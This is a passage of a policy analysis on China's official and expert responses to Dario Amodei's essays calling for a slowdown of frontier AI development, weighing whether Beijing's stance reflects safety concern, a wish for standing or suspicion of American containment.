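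Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that each country wants to make sure the other can't control a technology it depends on. If Washington wants China's cooperation on frontier safety while restricting its computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei could answer, without contradiction, that he wants Chinese companies to be careful and to have fewer chips, but that gives Beijing little reason to agree.

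Chinese technical officials took the danger more seriously than the foreign ministry's tone implied. On the day Guo spoke, TC260 released the third version of its risk framework. The framework's warnings about self-improving AI and models that break out of tests are close to Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, but it does not propose his remedy. Ten days later, Xi told Trump that their governments could continue their AI dialogue, so the ministry's scorn was not a refusal to discuss AI safety.

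### Calls for a slowdown that Beijing ignored

Beijing's response to calls for a slowdown is easier to judge from the months before the essay. In June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies publicly said that safety might require deliberately slowing AI development. Sheehan and Zhuang report that these calls received some coverage in mainstream Chinese media but prompted no official statement or major policy debate.

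There is no sign that Xi or any other Chinese official welcomed the American calls for caution, which counts against the claim that Beijing's safety moves are meant to slow its rival. The employees' petition was especially useful to anyone who wanted American AI to slow down, because it came from inside the companies and was hard to dismiss as uninformed. Xi also had an easy opportunity to endorse the calls in July, when he warned about loss of control of AI at the Shanghai conference a few weeks after Anthropic's statement.

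The silence is also weak evidence against the view that China's concern is sincere. A badly frightened government would have wanted to know whether these Americans were serious, and it could have said that China would consider slowing down if they did. Beijing didn't say this, which suggests that slowing down wasn't a priority for China's leaders that summer, either as a safety measure or as a trick.

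As a rough illustration, suppose an analyst considers three main motives equally likely: fear of catastrophe, a wish for standing, and a wish to slow the United States. If the chance of official silence is 0.6 under each of the first two motives and 0.3 under the third, then silence lowers the probability of the third from 0.33 to 0.20 and raises the other two to 0.40 each.

The conclusion shouldn't be much stronger than that, because governments seldom answer petitions from foreign companies' employees. The "fearmongering" remark was a reply to a reporter, so part of the difference between July and September may be that a reporter asked about the essay. Anthropic's June statement is also a less reliable test than the petition, because the company was already known for supporting chip controls.

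Those who believe Beijing encourages calls for an AI slowdown to hold back the United States could reply that open praise would have backfired. Trump has already called the slowdown campaign a conspiracy that could help China, and Chinese praise would have strengthened his case. A clever government would have kept quiet or even complained. This is possible, but it makes the claim nearly impossible to test, because praise, silence and hostility would all confirm it. The claim needs separate evidence, such as instructions or money from Beijing to people campaigning for a slowdown in America, and Trump's remark provides none.

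### Skepticism outside the ministries

The wider Chinese discussion was calmer than the official one. Sheehan and Zhuang found that much of the coverage in China's technology and business media was fairly factual, tracking which American executives supported pacing and describing the different camps. Many skeptics doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. Neither doubt is unique to China. In the United States, the Council on Foreign Relations' article *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* has a section titled "Why the AI race can't slow down".

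The influential policy specialists who told Sheehan and Zhuang they were interested in pacing also described growing concern about frontier risks. Their comments are the best evidence that a Chinese slowdown has any support among people who advise the government, but they are hard to weigh because readers don't know who the specialists are, how many there were, or whether they would say the same to a minister. Chinese experts who talk to Carnegie researchers about AI safety also probably worry about it more than their colleagues do.

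Zeng Yi, a Chinese government adviser, publicly supported a pause as early as 2023, before Amodei, the American executive now most closely associated with the idea. Amodei's essay dismisses pausing in 2023, arguing that the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

Chinese companies show much less interest in slowing down. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026, in which DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng appears devoted to building artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that matches or exceeds human experts in most fields. Chorzempa says other Chinese developers have told investors about their efforts to get AI to improve itself, though he considers himself an outlier in how seriously he takes these ambitions. If he is right, Chinese companies are trying to start the process that frightened Amodei into asking for a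 slowdown.

Chinese leaders may also expect AI to develop differently than Americans do. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans judge every new development in AI by whether it brings general intelligence closer, while China's political leaders have not assumed that AI is heading there. Xi mostly sees AI as a tool for improving many industries. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab adds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to arrive slowly, through robots and experience of the physical world, whereas Silicon Valley expects it to arrive suddenly, through software that improves itself.

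The simplest explanation for Beijing's silence in June and July may be that its leaders don't expect an intelligence explosion. A leader who doesn't expect one would see a plan to slow it down as a response to an American problem. He would have little reason to join, and might well suspect that the Americans had another purpose. If so, Beijing is also less frightened than the sincere-concern reading suggests, at least about AI that improves itself. That could change quickly after an incident in China.

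Bessent's statement that the Chinese "won't pause" remains unproven. Sheehan accepts that the two countries face a real prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. But he doubts that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive and permanent advantage, which is one of the assumptions that make the dilemma look so severe. He says nuclear security specialists find this assumption hard to accept. If they are right, falling a few months behind would be less dangerous than Bessent believes, and both governments could risk more restraint.

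### The containment reading

Many Chinese commentators think Americans talk about AI safety in order to contain China. Telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Qi that when a leader finds it harder to stay ahead, "you want everyone else to slow down". He predicted that no American company would slow down itself. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead.

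According to Stan, Xiang Ligang, another technology commentator, made the more careful argument that Amodei says he needs China's cooperation while trying to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. In May, Xiao had recommended that China and the United States exchange methods for testing AI, so suspicion of Anthropic's motives doesn't rule out wanting to cooperate with Americans on safety.

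Some good evidence supports reading calls to slow AI development as an attempt to contain China. Amodei openly wants to preserve the American lead, and American companies have a history of using China to get what they want from their own government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear of losing an AI race to 2017 and argues that this fear has distorted the debate about AI governance in both countries.

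But the timing of the calls is weak evidence for Ma's theory. He says American companies want to slow down because Chinese models have improved, while Amodei says it is because AI has become more dangerous. Both changes happened in the same months, so the timing fits either explanation.

A bigger problem is that the title of Qi's article suggests "slow down" and "no moratorium" are not really in conflict. If Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who refuse are both containing China, nothing an American does about the pace of AI could count against the theory that the US is containing China. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, complained to Qi that Americans assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others, but some of the Chinese experts in the article make the same mistake about Americans.

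The commerce ministry also attributed a private executive's opinions to the United States. President Trump rejected the essay's central proposal the same day Guo criticized it. If Washington had wanted to use a slowdown to hold China back, Trump probably would not have called it a conspiracy that could help China. The chip controls, however, are American policy and do hold China back.

Amodei does better on the earlier tests than the containment reading predicts, though not consistently. He was working on AI risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed and before China was a serious competitor in this kind of AI. His first commitment, to embedded evaluators, didn't depend on any action by China or any new chip rule. But on November 30 he linked safety to chips again, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls" (Amodei,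 2026). He also asked Congress for three bills on chip controls, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

This time, however, Anthropic also slowed down. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and will delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Ma had said 11 weeks earlier that no company would do anything like this.

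Anthropic's delay is a real but small sacrifice. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than the one Anthropic has adopted. The company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected much damage. But the delay gives OpenAI and Google, as well as DeepSeek, a chance to get ahead, which is odd if Anthropic's only aim is to contain China.

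Beijing had apparently not responded to the second essay by early December, when it was only a few days old. Like the first essay, it has the defect of asking for restraint and chip controls together. The six-week delay is different because Anthropic has already chosen to slow down and has not made the delay conditional on anything China does. If a reporter asked the foreign ministry about the delay alone, and whether a Chinese company might do the same, the answer would be better evidence of Beijing's view of restraint than the "fearmongering" remark was.
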